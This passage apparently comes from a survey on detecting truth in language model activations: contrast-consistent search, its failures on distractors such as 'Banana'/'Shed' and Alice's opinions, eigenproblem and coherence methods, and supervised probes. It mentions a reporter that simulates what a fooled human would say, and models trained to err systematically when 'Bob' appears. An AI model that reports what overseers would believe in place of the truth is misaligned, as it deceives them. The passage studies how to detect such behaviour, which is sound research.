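The first two are false, but the three are consistent. If "is in" stands for a relation that holds only between Riga and Estonia and between Oslo and Norway, all three sentences are true. Putnam showed that a reinterpretation like this can make any consistent theory true, as long as its observable consequences are true and there are the right number of objects. As Demopoulos and Friedman put it, an account of reference that can't exclude such interpretations makes the theory true as a matter of logic.

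In a milder version of the argument, the words change their reference but the sentences keep their truth values. For example, "Riga" could refer to Oslo and "Oslo" to Riga, with "is in" adjusted to match. "Riga is in Latvia" would then be about Oslo but still be true. This permutation does not change the extension of "true", so it creates no rival to truth, unlike the reinterpretation that put Riga in Estonia.

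Training a reporter could produce an interpretation of the harmful kind. The reporter is like a dictionary that links English words to the predictor's internal states, and training favours dictionaries that make the human teacher's answers true. If the teacher has been fooled and answers that the diamond is in the vault, a dictionary that links "the diamond" to the predictor's state for the *image* of a diamond makes this answer true. Unlike the human simulator, this reporter does read the predictor's account of the situation and report what it finds there, but its dictionary links the words to the wrong states.

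Logic allows the reporter to fit the teacher's answers with a bad dictionary. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. Anything that follows from those sentences is also true under it, so a researcher couldn't expose the bad dictionary by testing it on logical consequences of the teacher's answers, though new answers that don't follow from the old ones might expose it. The theorem doesn't show that the predictor's states are rich enough to supply such an interpretation, or that training would find it.

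### Searching only among learned features

The obvious reply is that a researcher searches only among the features a particular model has learned, not among every conceivable relation, and few of those features may behave like truth.

Hänni, writing for a team of AI safety researchers, develops this reply using Ramsification, a technique named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It picks out concepts by the relations they stand in. Start with a theory Θ that contains familiar terms O and unexplained terms T, and replace the unexplained terms with variables:

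$$\Theta(O_1,\dots,O_n;\,T_1,\dots,T_m) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \exists \tau_1 \dots \exists \tau_m\; \Theta(O_1,\dots,O_n;\,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m)$$

Hänni's example is a tiny theory of three sentences: electrons have charge, things with charge tickle you, and electrons cause lightning. Someone who has never heard of electrons or charge can look for whatever pair of meanings makes these sentences as close to true as possible.

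Burns and colleagues' method fits this description. They use two constraints on the scores of a statement and its negation as the theory and search the model's activations for something that satisfies it.

Newman's objection applies directly to Ramsification, and Hänni expects that some convoluted meanings will always fit the theory. To address this, Hänni proposes considering only features that a machine has learned because they are useful. Hänni also argues that if a few constraints are enough to find a concept, it must be very natural for the model, because a short description picks it out. If a probe needs many labels to find a feature, that is weaker evidence that the feature is natural.

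In practice, researchers can't neatly restrict the search to a model's features. When Hänni wrote, nobody had a method for listing them all. Burns and colleagues searched over every direction in a layer's activation space, and many of those directions don't correspond to anything the model has learned.

Searching over directions can exclude very little. In the toy example of Paris and Riga, the activations had only two entries, but the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) already gave all four valuations. The same can happen in a real model with 4,096 entries per activation. Take n statements with their negations, and choose any valuation you like. A probe with b = 0 matches it if

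$$w \cdot h = 3 \ \text{ for the sentence counted true}, \qquad w \cdot h = -3 \ \text{ for the one counted false}$$

in each pair. The scores are then about 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 1. This makes 2n equations with 4,096 unknowns. They always have a solution if the activations are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and this is possible for up to 2,048 pairs. So on a few hundred statements there may be a direction for every valuation.

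A direction built in this way need not stay consistent on new statements. The researcher can test it on new pairs without labels, and many of the scores will probably no longer add up to 1. A direction that stays consistent on new pairs is more likely to reflect something the model has learned.

David Lewis gave a philosophical version of the same reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that every set of things corresponds to a property, but that only some properties are natural. Being a mammal is a good candidate, while being either a teaspoon or a moon of Jupiter is not. Lewis used this distinction to answer Putnam, arguing that of all the interpretations that fit what we say, the right one assigns our words the most natural properties.

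Rudolf Carnap had tried something similar in 1928, when he noticed that his structural definitions fitted too many relations. He limited them to "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that people can experience, and proposed treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman reject this, as Newman had rejected the idea that some relations are more important than others. The reply works better for language models, because researchers can investigate by experiment which features a model has learned. But a researcher who relies on such experiments is no longer using a purely formal test.

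Some deflationists would add that truth isn't a natural property in Lewis's sense. If they are right, a model may still have a feature for truth, because a feature can help predict text even when the sentences it picks out have little in common.

### "What people say" as a learned feature

A natural feature isn't necessarily truth. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, each contrast pair was a question answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". Hänni notes that "ends in Yes" satisfies both of their constraints perfectly and is a very prominent feature of the text. Burns and colleagues had to remove it before searching, by subtracting the average activation for each ending. They could do this because they knew what the unwanted feature was.

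Hänni expects similar trouble with other concepts. To find a model's preferences, one could look for a feature whose ranking of gambles satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice. But ranking gambles by the average value of any quantity, such as the money they pay, satisfies those axioms.

"What people say" is a more serious rival than the last word of an answer. When a writer is mistaken, a feature for what the writer would say predicts the next words better than a feature for truth, so there is good reason to expect a model to learn what various kinds of people would say. The model may also learn to represent truth, since facts help to predict what informed people write, but in that case both features are natural and both may pass the test.

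Preferring simpler features might not be enough to distinguish truth from its rivals. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity, hoping to rule out the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator only has to find where the predictor stores each concept. But the translation gets more complicated as the predictor's representation of the world becomes larger and less like ours, and eventually the human simulator is simpler. In a language model, the simulator may be simpler still, because the model may already contain a representation of what people would say.

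The reply does make the problem much smaller. With a thousand independent statements and every valuation still possible, a researcher would need a thousand labels. If only eight learned features pass the consequence test, three labels may be enough, provided each question halves the remaining candidates. The labels have to be on questions where the candidates disagree. Popular misconceptions can separate truth from "most people believe it". To separate truth from "an informed person would say so", the researcher needs a question that informed people get wrong, and she has to know the right answer herself.

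## Finding a truth direction from consistency alone

A researcher can use the negation rule to train a probe as well as to test one. Burns and colleagues did this with contrast-consistent search, a training procedure that looks for weights whose scores obey the rule on hundreds of pairs at once. It uses neither labels nor the model's own answers.

### How the search works

The researcher turns each yes–no question into a contrast pair, such as "Is Riga in Estonia? Yes" and "Is Riga in Estonia? No". One of the two texts is true, and she doesn't need to know which. She labels the "Yes" text x⁺ and the "No" text x⁻, runs both through the model, and keeps the activation at the last token of each.

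Before searching, she has to remove the difference in the last word. She subtracts the average activation of the "Yes" texts from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. Here is the effect on the toy activations for Paris and Riga, with plain and negated statements as the two halves:

| Statement | Activation | Average for its half | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
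| Riga is in Estonia. | (2, −2) | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Paris is not in France. | (−2, −2) | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Riga is not in Estonia. | (−2, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The subtraction leaves only the entry for truth. The probe w = (1, 0), which passed the negation test by detecting the word "not", now scores every statement 0.5. But if both plain statements had been true, the subtraction would have erased truth as well. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the answers in their datasets, which requires labels.

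Next she fits a linear probe p, adjusting its weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket, called the consistency term, is the negation rule with scores in place of truth values. It is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The remaining term, called the confidence term, is zero only when at least one of the two texts scores 0, so minimising it pushes the scores towards a definite verdict.

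| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both terms are necessary, because a probe could otherwise reach zero loss by scoring every statement 0.5 (without the confidence term) or 0 (without the consistency term). Burns and colleagues read the confidence term as the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. But the loss applies this law to the scores, which are meant as probabilities. For someone who hasn't counted the leaves, 0.5 is the sensible score for the sentence about the oak in Sherwood Forest, but it gives a loss of 0.25.

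The top two rows of the table show opposite answers with the same loss. Reversing the verdict on every pair, which is the true/false swap again, therefore leaves the total loss unchanged, and so does reversing it on just one pair.

To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.85, which counts as "yes".

### The accuracies of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six language models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with the threshold set so that half the answers went each way, averaged 67.2%.

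They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This barely changed most models' accuracy. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, but the accuracy of the probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This was good evidence that the method doesn't just read off the model's next answer.

A probe trained with labels on the same activations averaged 83.7% accuracy, so the activations contained information about the answers that the search for consistency failed to find. This comparison is still useful, although all of these models are long out of date.

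### Any feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth at all. Take any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. Now let

$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is zero. The confidence term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. So a probe that answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters has a loss of zero.

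Real probes never quite reach 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches them, so the researchers proved a second theorem for ordinary scores. It needs a small repair to the loss. Reversing the weights of a probe turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.1, 0.8) and lowers the loss from 0.05 to 0.02, which means the original loss favours low scores for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the confidence term with

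$$\min\{p(x^+),\ p(x^-),\ 1-p(x^+),\ 1-p(x^-)\}^2$$

and now both pairs of scores cost 0.02. With this loss, take any trained probe and any list of answers you like. Wherever the probe's answer differs from your list, replace each of its two scores with 1 minus that score. The new probe gives exactly the answers on your list, at exactly the old loss. Since the list can be anything, all 2ⁿ ways of answering n questions do equally well.

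The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean a linear probe can express them, or that training would find one. If the loss doesn't distinguish between the candidates, something else must determine which one training finds, such as how strongly each feature shows up in the activations or where training starts. The experiments were meant to identify that factor.

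### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues worked mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews in contrast pairs, with each review in two prompts, one saying it was positive and the other saying it was negative. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search recovered the actual sentiment well. Then they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half.

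Accuracy on sentiment dropped to 50%, no better than chance. The researchers trained each probe from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data also picked up the words: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data spread out most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

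Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so to give them opposite scores, the probe needs a direction that depends on the combination of sentiment label and final word. It must be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. The result implies that Chinchilla's activations contained such a direction, and that it was more prominent than the one for sentiment.

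The banana example was unrealistic, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies. Each review was followed by a statement, chosen at random, that Alice thought it was positive or negative. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice's opinion was repeated emphatically.

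The training run in this experiment seems to have found the rival "an informed person would say so". But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the experiment doesn't show whether the probe represents what Alice believes or only detects whether the last word of the text matches the word used for her opinion.

A third version has no such word to match. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt included examples that Alice had answered. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she always answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, for which the prompt didn't include Alice's answer, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would have given, and the rest predicted the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the correct topic.

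The researchers had planted a distraction in all three cases. For a more natural test, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and varied only the wording of the prompt. Accuracy was poor with a plain question-and-answer prompt. It improved when the prompt began with instructions to read each question literally and avoid common myths, especially for PCA and k-means. Someone without labels could not have known which wording to trust. On other models, the wording affected accuracy less systematically.

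One can try to subtract the distraction, as Burns and colleagues did with "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the activations and then normalising within each cluster. If "Banana" and "Shed" form two clusters, each has its own average for the "positive" texts and for the "negative" ones, and subtracting these averages removes the combination that the probe had detected. This raised accuracy in various settings, but it relies on the clusters following the distraction. If they separated the questions whose answer is "yes" from those whose answer is "no", the same subtraction would remove the difference between true and false texts.

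### How much work the negation rule does

In the toy example, once the averages are subtracted, every direction except (1, 0) and its reverse perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones, up to the swap. A researcher could pick w at random, check which end fits the labels better, and report 100% accuracy, because pairing the statements and subtracting the averages has already separated true from false.

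In real models, too, untrained probes can do far better than 50% on easy datasets. Fabien Roger proposed them as a baseline in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used random weights as the lower baseline in their comparisons. They also credit Roger with building several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Low loss therefore doesn't identify a unique direction, but the differences between directions may matter less than they seem to, because two probes that are each right on 90% of the questions must agree on at least 80% of them.

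Farquhar and colleagues suspected that the consistency term contributes little, because contrast-consistent search and PCA gave similar answers. They describe PCA as ignoring consistency entirely. A team at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, disagrees, because this version of PCA works on the difference between the two activations in a pair. Let a be the total w·h for x⁺, and b the total for x⁻. The spread of their difference is

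$$\mathrm{Var}(a - b) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)$$

which is largest when a and b vary widely and when b is low whenever a is high. So PCA on differences already rewards something like the negation rule, and its agreement with contrast-consistent search says less about consistency than it appeared to.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama-2-7b, using five datasets on which the full method worked well.

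| Loss used in training | Range of average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 87–100% |
| Confidence term only | 81–100% |
| Consistency term only | 60–70% |

Without the confidence term, training might have settled on scoring everything 0.5. Schouten and Bloem checked this by fixing the length of w and removing the directions along which the training data don't vary. The consistency term alone still reached only 58–77%. They concluded that the confidence term matters because it pulls w towards directions along which the activations vary widely. Truth is often one of those directions in contrast pairs, because the researcher built the pairs to differ in truth.

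This is a difficulty for the disquotational criterion, because the only part of the loss that follows from the T-schema is the weaker of the two guides to truth. The other part favours whatever feature is prominent, including Alice's opinion.

### Grading every direction at once

Schouten and Bloem's explanation for the failure of the consistency term leads to a better method. For a linear probe with b = 0, the scores add up to 1 exactly when a = −b, writing a and b for the two totals as before. But along a direction in which nothing varies much, a and b are both close to zero, so their sum is too. The rule then holds almost automatically and shows nothing. What matters is whether a + b is small compared with a and b themselves. One way to measure this is

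$$\sum (a+b)^2 - \sum (a^2 + b^2) = 2\sum ab$$

with the sums taken over all pairs and w kept at length 1. A good direction makes this strongly negative, which happens when a and b are large and have opposite signs.

In the toy example, the direction (0, 1) gives a = 2 and b = −2 for Paris, and a = −2 and b = 2 for Riga, so the measure is 2 × (−4 − 4) = −16. The direction (1, 0) gives 0. Reversing w changes the signs of both a and b but not their product, so the method doesn't identify which end is "true" either.

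Finding the w with the most negative value is an eigenproblem, a standard calculation in linear algebra that needs no random start or gradual training. It also returns a full set of perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) for how strongly the pairs contrast along it. On datasets where contrast-consistent search gave the same accuracy from every starting point, the eigenproblem matched that accuracy almost exactly. On other datasets, its accuracy mostly fell between those of the best and worst contrast-consistent search runs.

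This method is closely related to PCA on differences. It keeps the covariance part of EleutherAI's formula but drops the two variances. This matters a great deal on some data. For activations taken at the full stop after statements about cities, PCA was 51% accurate and the eigenproblem was 99% accurate. Consistency can therefore be used to find a truth direction, provided that the researcher measures it relative to the size of the totals.

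The spectrum, or list of eigenvalues, shows how many directions are competing. For a set of Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, so the pairs contrasted mainly in one respect. The eigenvalues were closer in size for the datasets on which contrast-consistent search had been unreliable.

The most interesting case was COPA, a collection of questions about cause and effect. A typical question is whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. Contrast-consistent search did little better than guessing on these questions. The spectrum had two large eigenvalues. Schouten and Bloem looked at the answers with the most extreme totals along the direction with the largest eigenvalue, and found that this direction tracked whether an event was pleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer that the guests went hungry had a total of 3.2,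 and the answer that they were gracious had a total of −2.3. Using the direction with the second-largest eigenvalue to choose between answers gave the plausible one 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 contrast-consistent runs.

On COPA, then, a truth-like direction existed, but a feature unrelated to truth satisfied the negation rule more strongly. Schouten and Bloem could see from the spectrum, without labels, that there were competing directions. However, they had to read the examples to see that the top direction was about pleasantness, and they needed the correct answers to see that the next one was about plausibility.

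They also gave the model four versions of each statement about a city, plain or negated, with the right country or a wrong one. Four statements can be divided into two equal groups in three ways: by truth, by whether the country is right, and by whether the word "not" appears. The three strongest directions matched these divisions, with truth first. All three were available to the method, as the toy example would suggest.

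### Adding paraphrases and "and"

If negation alone admits too many candidates, we can add other constraints that the schema implies. For example, someone who accepts that Riga is in Estonia if and only if Estonia contains Riga can derive from the schema that "Riga is in Estonia" is true exactly when "Estonia contains Riga" is. A truth predicate must therefore treat paraphrases alike. This rule goes slightly beyond the schema, because someone has to judge that the two sentences mean the same thing.

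EleutherAI's team built this into a method called VINC-S. It grades a direction on four things and finds the best one by solving an eigenproblem:

- how widely the scores vary
- how little they change between paraphrases
- how strongly a statement and its negation move in opposite directions
- how well the direction separates any labelled examples, if there are some

The team tested it on a benchmark of models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully when "Alice" appears. They trained probes on easy questions in prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on harder questions in prompts containing "Bob". A good probe should keep tracking the truth even when the model answers incorrectly. They used the same measure as Poulis and colleagues, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

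Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S scored 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the direction from the average false example to the average true one and 0.611 for PCA on differences. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly, but the reward for negation consistency made the results worse. The team judged the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. They also note that their test was flawed because it used activations at the answer, a position these models had not been trained on.

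The training loss could also include the rule for "and". A feature that assigns true or false to questions at random, as the inserted "Banana" and "Shed" did, can always satisfy the negation rule. But the rule for "and" allows only four of the eight ways to assign true or false to the statements a, b and "a and b", so the random feature passes with probability one half. With ten separate triples, its chance of passing all of them is 1 in 1,024. Adding this rule would therefore eliminate nearly all arbitrary features.

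An extra consistency rule would not exclude a feature that represents Alice's opinions if those opinions are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that add such rules to have the same problem with features for other people's beliefs. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few such features, so a researcher could list them and sort through them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because training to predict internet text rewards a model for representing the beliefs associated with many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people.

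### Searching for labels instead of a direction

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called internal coherence maximisation. The method searches for a way to label each claim in a dataset "True" or "False", and so for an extension, the set of claims labelled "True". It doesn't use the model's activations.

It grades a set of labels D by

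$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here y_i is the label of claim x_i, and P is the probability the model assigns to y_i as the next label when given the other claims with their labels. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, which Wen and colleagues call mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both labelled "True", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

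Their example has two claims about honesty and lying, each saying that one is more harmless than the other, and two matching claims about writing correct code and hacking the tests that check it. The rule against contradictions requires exactly one "True" in each pair, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Mutual predictability then favours the set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless, because those labels follow a single idea the model already has. The reverse labelling is just as orderly, but the model assigns it a lower probability, having learned from text how people use "harmless" and "true". The method therefore avoids the true/false swap, but only by relying on the model's grasp of the English word "true".

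Scoring every possible set of labels is infeasible, so the algorithm builds one up gradually. It gives random labels to eight claims, then repeatedly picks a claim, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise U and sometimes keeps changes that lower it, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck on early mistakes. It can also revisit and correct old labels. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

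Wen and colleagues then trained or prompted Llama 3 models with the labels and compared the results with those from labels supplied by people or datasets:

| Task | Coherence labels | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
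| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The figures for contrast-consistent search are inflated because Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer and orientation. The blog posts come closest here to a question that people can't answer. Human annotators got 60% right, so their labels would have been a poor guide, but the bloggers' own reports supplied the correct answers. The TruthfulQA result is also encouraging, since a direction that represented what most people believe should do badly on questions chosen to target common misconceptions.

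The rule against contradictions again mattered less than one might expect on TruthfulQA, where dropping it made the results only moderately worse. But it was crucial for comparing replies, because without it the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to mutual predictability, which doesn't follow from the T-schema. Like Hänni's restriction to learned features, it rests on the hope that truth is among the most natural ideas for a model.

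The method fails when the intended idea isn't natural to the model. Wen and colleagues constructed pairs of poems in which one poem mentioned the sun, and they labelled that poem as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. The researchers designed the task to be impossible, since no method without labels could be expected to guess an arbitrary preference. A search for coherent labels returns a set of labels whether or not it has found the intended one, so the researchers could detect the failure only by comparing the results with the sun labels they had withheld.

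*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when and why this kind of method works. It treats coherence as a measure of simplicity, so the most coherent set of labels is the one with the shortest description for the pretrained model. Preferring short descriptions guards against overfitting, which means learning rules that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. One of the paper's theorems shows that the approach succeeds when the model's expectations before training closely approximate the process that generates the data. When the task is to label claims as true, this condition means that the model's expectations already follow the truth closely. Whether they do depends on facts about the world, so we can't determine it from the coherence of the labels.

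Canavan and colleagues, who compared methods with and without labels, also tried pooling several predictors and combining label-free methods with methods that learn from easy labelled cases. Both approaches sometimes improved on the existing techniques, but neither was reliable on their three types of hard dataset.

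## Finding a truth direction from labelled statements

A researcher with labelled statements can choose weights that correctly sort them as true or false, so she doesn't need truth to be the most prominent feature in the activations or the one that best fits the negation rule. It is harder to find out which other statements those weights sort correctly.

### How labels fix the weights

The usual method is logistic regression. Write y = 1 for a statement labelled true and y = 0 for one labelled false, and let s be the probe's score. The loss for that statement is

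$$-\big[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\big]$$

A true statement that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30, so the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Training adjusts w to lower the average loss. If some direction separates all the true training statements from all the false ones, training gradually turns w towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe this way on 1,116 labelled statements about cities and kept another 478 for testing.

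In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark propose a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which needs no training:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average of the false ones. In the toy example of Paris and Riga, the two true statements average (0, 2) and the two false ones average (0, −2). The difference μ⁺ − μ⁻ is (0, 4), which points along the second entry, the one for truth.

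The two methods can pick different directions from the same labels. Suppose that truth shifts the activation by (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and that the city's fame shifts it by (3, 3) for a famous city and (−3, −3) for an obscure one.

| Statement | Activation | Mass-mean, w = (1, 0) | Logistic regression, w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | (4, 3) | 4 | 1 |
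| True, obscure city | (−2, −3) | −2 | 1 |
| False, famous city | (2, 3) | 2 | −1 |
| False, obscure city | (−4, −3) | −4 | −1 |

The mass-mean probe gets half of these wrong, while logistic regression gets them all right because its direction is perpendicular to the diagonal, so fame has no effect on the score. But truth shifts the activations along (1, 0), which is the direction the mass-mean probe found. A direction that classifies well can therefore be a poor estimate of the direction along which the model represents truth.

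Marks and Tegmark designed the mass-mean probe to address this problem. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training set, they multiply w by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together within each group. This tilts the probe towards the logistic direction. They prove that the two directions coincide if the data are unlimited and both groups have the same spread.

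### What the labels leave open

Each activation has 4,096 entries, but there are only 1,116 labels, so the labels don't determine w uniquely. Adding any vector perpendicular to all the training activations to w changes no training score, and at least 2,980 such vectors are linearly independent. Which w results depends on the training procedure, which may, for example, favour small weights.

Testing a probe on statements outside its training set guards against an arbitrary choice of direction. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that scores every false statement above every true one has an AUROC of 0.

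In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao and colleagues used this measure to check whether a probe could create a truth direction by itself. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals. On the remaining 30%, the probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the model's real weights, all four reached 1.0. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned.

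This control doesn't establish that the learned feature represents truth. A plain statement about a city's location is true exactly when it names the right country. A feature for "this city and this country go together" would therefore sort all such statements correctly, including new ones, because it has the same extension as truth on that set.

### The failure on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier shows how this can mislead. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could combine the entries of an activation in more complicated ways than a linear probe can. Azaria and Mitchell studied two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained separate classifiers on five layers in the second half of each. They trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on another, so it had to work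 for facts unlike those in its training set.

The classifier's high accuracy suggested that language models represent truth internally. But Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) point out in *Truth is Universal* that every statement in its training set was affirmative. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested it on negated statements, and it failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

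Levinstein and Herrmann also found basic failures in Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search. They argued that both methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons too, even if language models have beliefs. They considered whether models have beliefs an empirical question, and rejected several arguments that models couldn't have any.

Testing a probe on negated statements checks a consequence of the T-schema. Suppose F applies to "Riga is in Estonia" exactly when Riga is in Estonia. If F also satisfies the negation rule, it must be correct on "Riga is not in Estonia". A probe that is correct on the plain statements but wrong on their negations therefore violates the rule.

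The test also requires no further knowledge of geography. Once the researcher has labelled the plain statements, she can label their negations by swapping "true" and "false", and she can work out the labels for statements joined by "and" or "or" from the labels of their parts. A new topic, however, requires her to know new facts. Supervised research thus uses the extensional criterion to train a probe and often the disquotational criterion to check it.

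AUROC is a lenient version of this check because it compares statements only with others in the same set. For example, a probe might score true plain statements 0.9 and false ones 0.7, and true negated statements 0.8 and false ones 0.6. Its AUROC is 1 on each set, but every score is above 0.5, so the probe classifies both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true.

### Transfer and intervention

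Marks and Tegmark responded to the failure on negations by building cleaner datasets. Each used a fixed template and statements simple enough that a model would very probably understand them. One set gave the locations of cities, another translated Spanish words, and a third compared numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". The first two had negated versions, and the third had a counterpart using "smaller". They also joined statements about cities with "and" and "or", and took less tidy claims from earlier research. They gave all of these to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

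They first looked for where the models represent whether a statement is true. They asked the 13-billion-parameter model whether Chicago is in Canada, then replaced one of its activations with the corresponding one from a run about Toronto. Replacing the activation at the end of the statement or at its full stop could push the answer towards "TRUE". They therefore used activations at the full stop for their probes, and several later studies also used the final token.

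Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements together with their opposites made them more accurate on other datasets. When they added negated statements about cities, most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words. More surprisingly, in the two larger models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, so they probably weren't relying on a feature specific to numbers.

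Their explanation is that training on both statements and their negations cancels some of the misleading features. In statements about cities, a close association between the two names goes with truth when the statement is plain and with falsehood when it is negated. The association therefore doesn't help a probe trained on both sets classify the statements, while truth still does.

They then tested whether the directions affect the model's answers. They showed a model two Spanish translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third for the model to judge. For a false third statement they added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the statement, and for a true one they subtracted it. Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus the average probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect is

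$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and a value of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled real truths. These are the effects for probes trained on plain and negated statements about cities:

| Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
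|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |

All three kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the mass-mean direction had by far the largest effect on the answers. We would expect this if logistic regression's direction had tilted away from the model's own, as it did in the example about famous cities.

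A more accurate probe can have a weaker effect. In the same model, the mass-mean direction from "larger than" statements alone had effects of 0.71 and 0.79. Adding "smaller than" statements made the probe more accurate on Spanish but reduced the effects to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this. The labels therefore don't determine which direction the model relies on, even when several probes classify the statements almost identically.

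### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated statements with a simple model of the activations:

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ_i is the average activation for one set of statements, such as negated statements about cities. τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

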